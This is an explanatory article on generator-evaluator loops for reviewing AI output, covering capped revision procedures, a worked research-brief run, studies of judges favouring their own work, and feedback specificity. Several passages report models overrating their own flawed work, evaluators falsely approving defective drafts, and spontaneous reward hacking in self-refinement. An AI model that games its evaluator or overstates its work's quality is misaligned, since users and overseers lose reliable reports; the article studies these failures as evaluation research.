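# Generator and evaluator loops for reviewing AI output: feedback, iteration limits and the comparison with generative adversarial networks

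## How a capped revision loop works

A generator-evaluator loop is a method for improving the output of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model, the generator, produces work such as a report, a computer program or a mathematical proof. A second model, the evaluator, judges the work and writes feedback on it. If the evaluator approves, the loop ends. Otherwise the generator revises the work and the evaluator judges it again. The evaluator may never approve the work, so developers usually cap the number of rounds, and the loop stops at the cap even without approval. The generator is also called the writer, author or solver, and the evaluator is also called the judge, critic, grader, reviewer or verifier.

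Researchers worked out the basic procedure in 2023. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it, for at most four iterations. This clearly beat a single attempt on most of the tasks tested. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among an actor, an evaluator that scores the attempt and a third model that turns the score into advice for the next try. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) groups these two with CRITIC, a system in which the model must check its work with a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, before it accepts a revision. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic introduced the name "evaluator-optimizer" in December 2024, when they listed the loop among five standard patterns for building with language models. Willison, in *Building effective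 agents*, described it as one model checking another's work in a loop. By 2026 Anthropic had built the loop into a product, so developers no longer had to write it themselves.

### The parts and the procedure

The evaluator works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the company's loop feature, includes the criterion that a data file "contains a price column with numeric values". The verdict is the evaluator's decision to approve the work or send it back. A round is one evaluation and, if the evaluator sends the work back, the revision that follows.

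Each model works only from its context window, which is all the text it can refer to while producing its next output, including the output itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Text is the only channel between the two models, so the generator sees the evaluator's objections only if the program copies them into its window. The same is true of the evaluator's access to the generator's reasoning.

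In outline the whole procedure is short:

```
draft = generator(task)
for round = 1 to cap:
    verdict, feedback = evaluator(rubric, draft)
    if verdict is "approve":
        return draft, "approved"
    if round < cap:
        draft = generator(task, draft, feedback)
return draft, "cap reached, not approved"
```

With a cap of N, the program calls the evaluator and the generator at most N times each, including the generator's call for the first draft. The condition before the revision line stops the program from revising after the last evaluation, because the evaluator would never check that revision.

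Both exits return a draft, so a user can tell whether the evaluator approved it only from the attached label. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), which sets out such procedures as plain-English instructions, has a retry loop capped at five attempts by default. When the loop stops at the cap, the program must report the work as incomplete so that nobody mistakes the last attempt for a success. Some loops have no cap. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a code recipe that accompanied Schluntz and Zhang's article, runs until the evaluator returns PASS. The evaluator can also return NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, but the code asks for another revision in either case.

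### A run from first draft to approval

Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a tutorial that Anthropic published in May, print the log of one loop from start to finish. The task was a one-page brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars in the United States, with quotations from at most six sources. It had to cover seven topics:

- the cost of building a station
- demand charges, which are fees that a utility bases on peak power draw
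- the level of use at which a station breaks even
- subsidy programs
- the finances of a named operator
- a skeptical source
- the split between hardware and installation costs

The generator received this list, while the evaluator used a much narrower rubric. It required the passage on demand charges to include a number, either dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost. The operator's profit or loss had to come from its most recent 10-K or 10-Q, the annual and quarterly reports that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the citation had to point to the filing itself. The evaluator also had to open every cited page, search it for the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim. Both roles used the same model and tools, but the platform started a fresh evaluator for each round in its own context window, with only the rubric and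 the brief to guide it. Nowicki and Bhat set the cap at five.

The generator searched or opened pages 18 times and wrote a draft of about 7,600 characters. The evaluator found that it covered five of the seven topics. The draft called demand charges the "single largest operational wildcard" but gave no figure for them, and the evaluator pointed out that a footnote in one of the brief's own sources, from the consultancy McKinsey, gave $20 per kilowatt. The draft also reported that the named operator, the charging company EVgo, lost $28.2 million in the first quarter of 2024, but it cited a news site and the rubric required an SEC filing. The citations had no other faults, as all six pages opened and all six quotations matched.

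In its revision, the generator added the $20 figure and used it to calculate $9,600 a month for a 480-kilowatt station. It also replaced the news site with a document on the SEC's website that gave EVgo's full-year 2024 loss as $126.7 million. The evaluator now counted six topics out of seven. The new document was EVgo's earnings press release, filed as Exhibit 99.1 to an 8-K, the form companies use to announce events between their regular reports. The rubric explicitly excluded press releases. A check of the web address alone would have accepted the citation, since the address was on sec.gov.

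After seven more searches and page visits, the generator found EVgo's 10-K for 2024 and cited its statement of operations as the new source for the $126.7 million loss in the brief. The figure itself did not change. The evaluator counted all seven topics and approved the brief. The run took three rounds and just under 13 minutes.

The approved brief still seems to break the rubric in two places. The rubric required the quoted words themselves to back the claim, but the quotation supporting EVgo's loss is a table heading that gives only the name of the statement and the years covered. The rubric also called for the most recent filing, and the brief used EVgo's report for 2024. The run took place in 2026, and EVgo has to report every quarter, so it should have had several newer filings by then. Approving work that does not meet the criteria is called a false approval. This one looks mild, because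 a reader who followed the link would presumably find the right number for 2024. Nowicki and Bhat do not mention either point.

A single run picked for a tutorial shows how the loop works but is little evidence of how often it succeeds. Anthropic's product announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), reports internal tests in which the feature raised success rates by as much as 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. The 10-point figure is the vendor's best case, and the announcement gives no overall average.

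### How a run ends

The charging brief ran on Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. The service reports one of five results when an evaluation ends or a user interrupts.

| Result | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The work meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| `needs_revision` | The evaluator found a gap and rounds remain | The generator revises |
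| `max_iterations_reached` | The rounds ran out without approval | The generator gets one closing turn, with no further evaluation, and the session goes idle |
| `failed` | The rubric does not apply to the work | The session goes idle |
| `interrupted` | The user stopped the run | The user can set a new task |

Of these, `needs_revision` is a step within the run and the other four are endings. The `failed` result covers cases that no revision could fix, such as when the task description specifies an answer in the chat but the rubric is written for a file. It doesn't indicate poor work. Three of the endings leave the session idle, so a developer who treats an idle session as finished work will eventually ship a draft that the evaluator rejected. The service numbers evaluations from zero, so the log of the charging brief lists its third-round approval under pass 2.

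Other products end the loop differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a user can type `/goal` and a condition, and a small separate model then reads the conversation after every turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, this evaluator returns "not yet met", "met" or, if it judges that nothing could satisfy the condition, "impossible", which ends the run. There is no built-in limit on turns, so the user has to write one into the condition, although the program halts if several turns in a row pass without tool use. In the equivalent feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the model that does the work also marks it complete, after an audit against test results, benchmark output or other evidence, so it is not strictly a generator–evaluator loop. Like the pseudocode above, OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* distinguishes a run that stops because its budget is exhausted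 from one that completes the goal.

### Best-of-N sampling, fixed tests and training

Best-of-N sampling is another technique that pairs a model's output with a check. The model makes N independent attempts at the same task, and a judge picks the best one. No attempt benefits from criticism of the others. If the generator had written three separate briefs on charging stations, all three might have taken EVgo's loss from a news article, and the judge could only have picked the best of three flawed briefs. A revision loop uses its later attempts to address the defects that the evaluator has named, but the attempts have to run one after another, and they all build on the same first draft.

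*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes two features that Microsoft added to its research assistant, Researcher, in March 2026. They are similar to both of these methods but match neither. With Council, a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a full report, and a third model summarizes where the reports agree and differ, without choosing a winner. With Critique, one model writes a draft, and another reviews it against a rubric and then writes the improved report. The draft never goes back to the model that wrote it, but the reviewer's role also differs from that of the verifier in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, which is told to return a verdict and a report but not to make the repair.

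A fixed test can also serve as the evaluator. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) treats unit tests (small programs that check other programs), proof checkers and trained models as variants of one template, in which the search stops once a candidate looks acceptable. The choice still makes a large difference to someone building a loop, because a well-made test gives the same answer every time but covers only what its author thought to specify, while an evaluator model can judge whether an argument makes sense but can be wrong. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), a system for competition problems, uses both. For mathematics, a tool called Comparator confirms that the generator has proved the assigned theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A reviewer model looks for misread problems and reward hacking (satisfying a check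 while defeating its purpose), and decides whether the work needs another revision.

Training differs from all of these because it changes the model itself. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and fine-tuning, as Anthropic's *Glossary* defines it, is further training of an existing model on additional data. A revision loop leaves the weights alone. The formula that Madaan and colleagues give for each revision makes this visible:

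$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the draft after $t$ revisions, $fb_t$ is the feedback on that draft, $p_{\text{refine}}$ is the instruction to revise, and the double bars join these texts end to end. The model $M$ has no index because every round uses the same model, and only its input text grows. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a method that spends extra computation when a model answers, without additional training. The input eventually approaches the limit of the context window, so Shinn and colleagues usually kept only one to three past reflections.

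Any improvement in the generator during a run therefore lasts only while the text stays in its context window. In a new session with a new brief, the model that wrote about EVgo could cite a press release again. Anthropic's service has a separate feature, called dreaming, that reviews past sessions and saves recurring mistakes as notes for later ones, but the model also receives those notes as text in its context window.

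## Why the evaluator is separate from the generator

The loop that wrote the charging brief used one model for both roles, yet the platform started a new evaluator every round and kept the generator's conversation from it. It would be simpler to ask the generator, at the end of its turn, whether the draft meets the rubric. The argument for the extra machinery has three premises:

1. Models overrate their own work.
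2. Separating the judging from the writing weakens that bias.
3. Developers can make a separate evaluator strict more easily than they can make an author self-critical.

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) of Anthropic describes trying to get Claude, the company's model, to design websites and build whole applications unaided. When Claude graded its own designs, it praised them confidently even if they were plainly mediocre. DeepSeek similarly reported that the generator of DeepSeekMath-V2 tended to claim that its flawed proofs were correct. Giving the grading to a second agent did not remove the leniency, because that agent was also a language model and graded model-written work generously. But Rajasekaran found it far easier to tune the second agent to be skeptical than the generator.

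"Separate" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them differs.

| What changes | How it works | What the two roles still share |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The same conversation continues, with an instruction to act as judge | The history, the weights and the evidence |
| The context window | The evaluator starts a new conversation that contains the work and the rubric | The weights, and often the evidence |
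| The model | A model with different weights does the judging | Possibly much of the training data |
| The tools or evidence | The evaluator runs the program, opens the cited pages or recomputes the figures | Possibly everything else |

A developer can combine these. The charging-brief loop used all of them except a different model.

### How much models favor their own work

Most studies of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves, have asked a judge to score an answer or to choose between two. A revision loop usually asks whether one piece of work meets each criterion in a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested that format with 12 models, each of which judged its own output and everyone else's. On two of the three benchmarks a program could work out the right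 verdict, because the criteria were things like "no commas" or whether a piece of code passes a certain test. For each judge $J$ and generator $G$ they measured the false-approval rate $O(J,G)$, which is the share of the criteria $G$ failed that $J$ passed anyway. They then took the ratio

$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A judge that is equally lenient toward its own answers and those of other models scores 1. On the coding benchmark, GPT-5 scored 20, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B scored 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8, while two of the 12 models scored below 1. GPT-5's score is less dramatic than it looks because 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares a small number of errors. On the instruction-following benchmark, almost every judge scored above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.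 On the third benchmark, which used medical conversations and more subjective criteria, GPT-5 favored its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, while the Claude and Llama judges showed no preference for their own.

Some apparent favoritism may be confusion, since a model that gets a question wrong is probably also a poor judge of other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four earlier studies with a control for this. Where a judge had compared its own wrong answer with a better one, they replaced its answer with a different model's wrong answer and asked again. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its original preference did not depend on authorship. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured.

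The remaining 10.4% was very uneven. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B was still 23 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B was 13 points less likely to. Larger models generally showed more of the bias. The control also weakens the rubric results less than it weakens the older ones, because the ratio that Pombal and colleagues used already compares a judge's errors about its own work with its errors about other models' work. When they grouped the coding tasks by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5 still scored between 7 and 15 in each of the three groups that contained relevant cases.

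Judges may favor their own work partly because they recognize its style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a common list. These selections had no prose style, and self-preference disappeared when no labels showed who had made them. Reports and programs do have a style, so self-preference may still affect a loop that reviews them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. That comparison can't settle which ranking was right, but an evaluator that shares the generator's preferences will not prompt it to improve much.

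The first premise therefore holds for many models and tasks, though early studies exaggerated the size of the effect. Neighboring models in the same test can differ so much that a developer can't infer the bias of one generator-evaluator pair from an average.

### A new prompt or a new conversation

The simplest way to separate the evaluator from the generator is to change only the prompt, for example by telling the model that somebody else wrote the draft. Results conflict on how such labels affect scores. Chae and colleagues found that judges raised the scores of anything labeled as their own and lowered the scores of anything labeled as another's, whoever had really made it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that revealing authorship reduced self-preference slightly, by about 8%, rather than increasing it as one would expect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution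 Bias*, found that naming the author made little difference to security ratings of code, where the averages usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. A label might help on some tasks, but it is a weak safeguard.

In the same study, where the work appeared in the conversation mattered much more. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 when the patch arrived in a user's message in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Most of the increase in ratings was for broken patches, which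 a loop most needs to catch.

The drop appeared when a model rated patches it had just written and largely vanished when it rated another model's. A developer who tests an evaluator on old examples could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold when the evaluator grades its own conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a related gap, in which models leave errors in their own output but fix the same errors when they appear to come from outside. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. In many cases, making the model produce a word such as "But" or "However" led it to correct the error, so the models evidently had the knowledge but did not use it.

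Pan, He and colleagues (2024) followed the problem through a whole loop in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise each one five times. The same model served as both author and judge, with a different system prompt for each role, and both roles used a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays for each model. The team also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score single essays from 1 to 10 without seeing the conversations that had produced them.

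When the GPT-3.5 author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell for the last essays. The gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When the two roles were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role then had more history than either had in the one-round condition. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both the human and judge scores kept rising. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge, being the same model, misinterpret the rubric in the same way, so the essays drift toward ones that only that model would rate highly. The effect was milder with GPT-4, and people rated its later essays higher.

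Both models are now old, 23 essays is a small sample, and a gap that fails a significance test may still exist. Also, none of the four combinations matches an evaluator with no history. Pan and colleagues came closer to that with an "offline" judge, the same GPT-3.5 scoring one essay at a time, and its scores stayed near the human ones. But the offline judge never sent feedback to the author, so the author could not adapt its writing to what the judge scored highly. A generator in a loop can always do this because it receives the evaluator's feedback, even if the evaluator has a fresh context window.

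A more direct test on a newer model produced weaker results. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then looked for the errors three times under each of four conditions. The scores below are F1 percentages, which combine the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found.

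| What the reviewer saw | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a fresh session | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| The whole original session | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| The whole original session and a first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Song reported that the fresh session with only the work came first in all three runs. In a corrected version, Song acknowledged that this was true only of the first run. Song also excluded one run of the ordinary self-review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not have been genuine model output. After these corrections, a review in a fresh session still beats a second review in the old session (p =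 0.004). It does not reliably beat a first review in the old session (p = 0.26) or a fresh review that also includes the original request (p = 0.057). If the excluded run were included, all three differences would be significant.

The result that held up is also confounded by language. Reviewers in fresh sessions wrote in English and those in the old session wrote in Korean, while the scoring program compared their findings with a list of the errors written in Korean. The errors were also deliberate, and a model may find its own accidental mistakes harder to spot. Even in the best condition, reviewers caught an average of only 1.4 of the five errors in each piece and reported about three problems that matched none of them.

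*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model of systems with several agents, reduces the question to a formula:

$$q_{\text{eff}} = q\,(1 - \rho)$$

Here $q$ is the share of the generator's errors that the verifier nominally catches, and $\rho$ is the degree to which the generator and verifier fail together. A verifier with a nominal catch rate of 80% and a $\rho$ of 0.5 catches only 40% of the errors. A fresh context window helps to the extent that it lowers $\rho$, which is plausible but not established, according to the paper. A proper test would run the same verifier prompt on the same work, both in the generator's context and in a fresh one. The coding experiment by Khullar and colleagues is quite close to that, and its results favor the fresh context, although it measured single ratings and not the quality of work produced by a loop.

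The second premise therefore has reasonable support for a new context window, but rather little when only the wording of the prompt changes. A new window also adds little processing. Song estimates that a review session processes about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 50,000 or more in a typical session that produces the work.

### Shared weights and shared blind spots

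A fresh context window doesn't change a model's weights. If a model learned in training to treat a press release as an official filing, a second copy will probably make the same mistake. When Pombal and colleagues had models judge isolated pieces of work, the models still favored their own output and, in many cases, that of related models.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what this costs, with 37 open models on nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science. A verifier saw a problem and an answer and labeled the answer correct or incorrect. Their measure of its usefulness is the verifier gain:

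$$\text{Gain} = P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{verifier accepts}) - P(\text{answer correct})$$

If a solver keeps trying until a verifier accepts an answer, the gain in accuracy depends heavily on how many wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain shrinks to about 3 points. A model judging its own answers tends to accept wrong ones.

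Models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from verifying those of related models, and most from verifying those of another family. The gain fell as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike. Better solvers also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, though they were more useful as verifiers for other families. A team that upgrades its generator and uses the same new model as evaluator may therefore get better drafts but catch a smaller share of the wrong ones.

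An evaluator has to be competent at the task as well as different from the generator. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) looked at competition math problems on which one model's repeated attempts were almost evenly divided. On these close cases, a verdict from a different model improved accuracy by 24.2 points, while one more attempt by the original model added nothing. When the researchers swapped the two models' roles, the gain became a loss of 11.2 points. In a coding test with a verifier about as accurate as the model it was checking, the loss was 24.5 points. A verifier chosen for its much higher accuracy brought a gain of 17.5 points. Each comparison rests on only 14 to 59 close cases, and the researchers picked some of the setups after seeing earlier results, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the reversal is enough to show that competence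 matters. It also matters in panels of judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

Another model is not always available, especially to someone already using the strongest one, but the evaluator can still look at different evidence. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the generator and verifier the same model and tools, and had the verifier check ten attempts at each task against the source files. One verifier agent investigates points where the attempts disagree. Another, in its own context window, tries to refute the points where they agree, and a third weighs the findings of both. In their worked example, the task is to report a company's revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report,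 one takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the currency as dollars. A majority vote would return 100 million dollars. The first agent checks the version history and settles on 120 million, and the second finds in the file's metadata that the currency is the euro.

The evaluator is a separate agent because agreement between copies of a model is poor evidence that an answer is correct. In a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed were wrong. Voting among the copies would not have exposed these shared errors. A verifier can find them by checking the source files, provided that it knows to look. A verifier with the same access to the files, but without the verification procedure and its library of known failure types, achieved only about half as much improvement in choosing the best attempt as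 one that had them.

### Anthropic's harness experiments

Rajasekaran's experiments, published in March 2026, combine a separate prompt with separate evidence. They test what Anthropic calls a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and runs the loop. The evaluator was an agent with its own instructions and with Playwright, a tool for operating a web browser, so it could click through a page before grading it. Rajasekaran, who took inspiration from generative adversarial networks, began with website design and wrote four criteria:

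- **Design quality:** colors, type, layout and images should form a coherent whole with a mood of its own.
- **Originality:** a human designer should be able to see deliberate choices. Stock components and familiar signs of AI design, such as purple gradients over white cards, fail.
- **Craft:** spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of type should be technically sound.
- **Functionality:** users should be able to find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

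Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the first two criteria carried more weight. Rajasekaran gave the evaluator examples that were already graded, to align its scores with human taste. Each site went through 5 to 15 rounds, which could take up to four hours. After each critique, the generator had to decide whether to refine the current design or abandon it for a different one.

The most striking run produced a site for an imaginary Dutch art museum. By the ninth round the generator had made a polished, fairly predictable dark landing page. In the tenth it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor and paintings on the walls, and visitors moved between galleries through doorways. Rajasekaran had not seen a leap like that from a single attempt.

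As the loop ran, the sites' scores rose and then leveled off, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Some of the benefit came before the evaluator gave any feedback. The generator and the evaluator both received the criteria, and even first drafts were noticeably better than sites made without them. A line in the criteria about the best designs being "museum quality" had the side effect of making the sites look more alike.

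The second experiment used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with the full harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. In the harness, a planning agent first expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, which the generator built in ten stages. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone. If the work fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the stage failed and the work went back to the generator.

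The single agent's program looked fine, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters appeared on the screen and did not respond to any input. The game worked in the harness version, though the physics was rough and one level had a wall too high to jump. The evaluator had caught faults that someone glancing at the screen would miss, such as a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only where the drag began and ended.

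Each comparison is a single run, and the person who built the system judged the results. The comparisons show that a loop like this can find and repair defects that make a program useless, but not how often it will. They also do not isolate the effect of separation, because the harness also had a planner, design guidance, a more ambitious specification and 18 times as long to work, and there was no comparison with a single agent that spent six hours and $200 checking its own work. The generator was told to evaluate its own work at the end of each stage before handing it over, so the faults that the evaluator reported had presumably survived a self-check. However, the evaluator's browser tests could explain why it caught them just as well as its independence could.

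The third premise, that a separate evaluator is easier to make strict, rests mainly on Rajasekaran's experience of tuning one. In early runs Claude, acting as the evaluator, would find a real defect, conclude that it was minor, and approve the work. It also tested the obvious paths through a program and neglected unusual cases. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for verdicts that a person would not have given, and rewrote the evaluator's prompt to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several cycles of this, and the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

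Making the evaluator strict took work, but it was possible. Rajasekaran reports no measured comparison, so we don't know whether the same effort would have made the generator equally self-critical. It is still plausible that a separate evaluator is easier to make strict, because a developer can tell it to distrust everything it reads without necessarily making the generator timid.

### Whether stronger models still need an evaluator

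Every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that these assumptions go stale as models improve, which happened during Rajasekaran's experiments when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The new model could build an application without dividing the work into stages, so the evaluator judged the whole build after the generator had finished. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably alone, but it still helped with the parts at the edge of the model's ability.

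Rajasekaran next asked the simplified harness for a digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music, that would run in a web browser. The run took just under four hours and cost $124.70. After the first build, which lasted more than two hours, the evaluator praised the design but found that several central features were only for display. For example, users could not move clips along the timeline, and there were no instrument panels. After the second build, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The finished program worked, but the evaluator could give little feedback on how the music sounded because Claude cannot hear.

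The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two rounds of rebuilding after the first two evaluations cost $42.77. An evaluator is cheap to run compared with the revisions it triggers, so if its objections are trivial, most of the wasted money will be spent on the generator.

Stronger models may gain less from checking their answers afterward because they already check themselves while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, against 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases can't show whether the checks were any good, though. The stronger models were also still useful as verifiers, and brought their largest gains when checking answers from other model families.

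Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that checking remains worthwhile on difficult work. The system built by Zhang and colleagues scored 6.4 points higher than a single attempt, averaged over five benchmarks of office and coding tasks, when Claude Opus 4.8 was both generator and verifier. The gain was 6.2 points with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Choosing the best of ten attempts accounted for 4.1 and 4.4 points of these gains respectively, and revising that attempt using the evidence accounted for the rest. Because the system uses ten attempts and several verifier agents, a loop with one draft and one evaluator might gain less. Still, the result suggests that a strong model can benefit from review by a copy of itself, as long as the copy consults the evidence.

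Anthropic's own figures for its outcomes feature, the product behind the charging brief, are consistent with this. Besides the gain of up to 10 points, the company reports that task success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. These figures all come from the company's internal tests of the complete product, so the rubric, the detailed feedback and the extra rounds could each account for part of the gain.

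A developer can test whether the evaluator helps by removing it and running the same tasks again. Rajasekaran first cut many parts of the harness at once, which lowered the quality and made it unclear which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

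## Feedback that names defects, and what a score is for

An independent evaluator may find every fault in a draft, but the draft improves only if the generator can work out from the feedback what to change. The evaluator can send back a number, a general comment or a description of a particular defect. The form of feedback affects how well the generator revises and how easily a program can manage the loop.

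### The parts of actionable feedback

Feedback is actionable when it gives the location of a defect, the criterion it breaks, the evidence, and what would count as a repair. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues used a simpler standard, prompting their model for feedback that was "specific", meaning it picked out phrases to change, and "actionable", meaning it proposed a change likely to help. In one of their examples, a function adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback identifies the loop as the reason the function is slow and recommends the formula n(n+1)/2, so it contains a location and a repair. A rubric can supply the criterion, and an evaluator that opens files or runs code can supply the evidence.

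Research on human learning supports a similar list. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people correct chatbots, draws on education and psychology for four properties of good feedback, which should be goal-referenced, actionable, articulated and progressive. The users in the study often left out the detail that would have made their comments actionable. In teaching, vague comments make learners work harder because they first have to figure out what the teacher wants.

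Suppose a generator has written a report for a town council about a new bus route. The third paragraph contains the sentence "Ridership rose sharply after the route opened." Criterion 4 of the rubric requires figures and dates for every claimed change, and the source files include the council's passenger counts. The evaluator could respond in any of these ways:

| Feedback | What the generator can do with it |
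|---|---|
| "6 out of 10." | Revise anything, or guess |
| "Make it clearer." | Simplify the wording throughout |
| "Paragraph 3 claims that ridership 'rose sharply'. Criterion 4 requires figures and dates. The council's table gives 1,900 trips a day in March 2025 and 2,600 in March 2026. The sentence should state both." | Correct one sentence and leave the rest alone |

A score shows how good the work is but not what to change. The missing four points could be due to the figures, a dull introduction or a wrong date, so the generator may rewrite paragraphs that were already fine. "Make it clearer" directs the generator to the style, which isn't the problem here. It might write "Many more people took the bus after the route opened", which is plainer but still breaks criterion 4. If the evaluator names the defect, the generator can check the objection against the council's table, which is useful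 because a specific objection can still be wrong. The next evaluator can check for the two figures, and the generator can still choose the wording.

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts of feedback matter separately. They trained a small model to take an answer and one criterion and produce a score, a reason for the score, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer, in that order. GPT-5 judged the rewritten answer better than the original in 73.5% of cases, compared with 60.5% for a version trained without the reasons, 61.6% for one trained without the suggestions and 62.4% for one that only rewrote the answer. A reason or a suggestion alone was therefore no better than neither. The same model wrote both the feedback and the revision, and GPT-5 had also written the training examples, so the result may not carry over to a loop with a separate evaluator.

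### Tests of specific and general feedback

In the best-known test, from the 2023 Self-Refine study, Madaan and colleagues compared their usual feedback with generic comments, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with no feedback. The model could still revise its output when it received no feedback.

| Task | None | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimization | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
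| Acronym generation | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Sentiment reversal | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |

Specific feedback scored highest on every task, but its lead on code optimization was small. The model sped up 23.9% of programs in a single attempt. Revising without feedback added 0.9 percentage points, generic comments another 1.2, and specific comments another 1.5. For acronyms, the score was 48.0 with no feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback, so being specific added only 2.4 points. It made a large difference only in sentiment reversal, where the model had to rewrite a passage to express the opposite feeling. The models were GPT-3.5 and an early ChatGPT, so the table is now mainly of historical interest.

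A cleaner comparison of feedback needs a known defect. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant errors in strong answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by reversing a condition in a program. The same model wrote feedback at three levels of detail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers, and a stronger model checked whether they had removed the planted error. On a subset of 400 answers for each model, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B removed the following shares of the errors:

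| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
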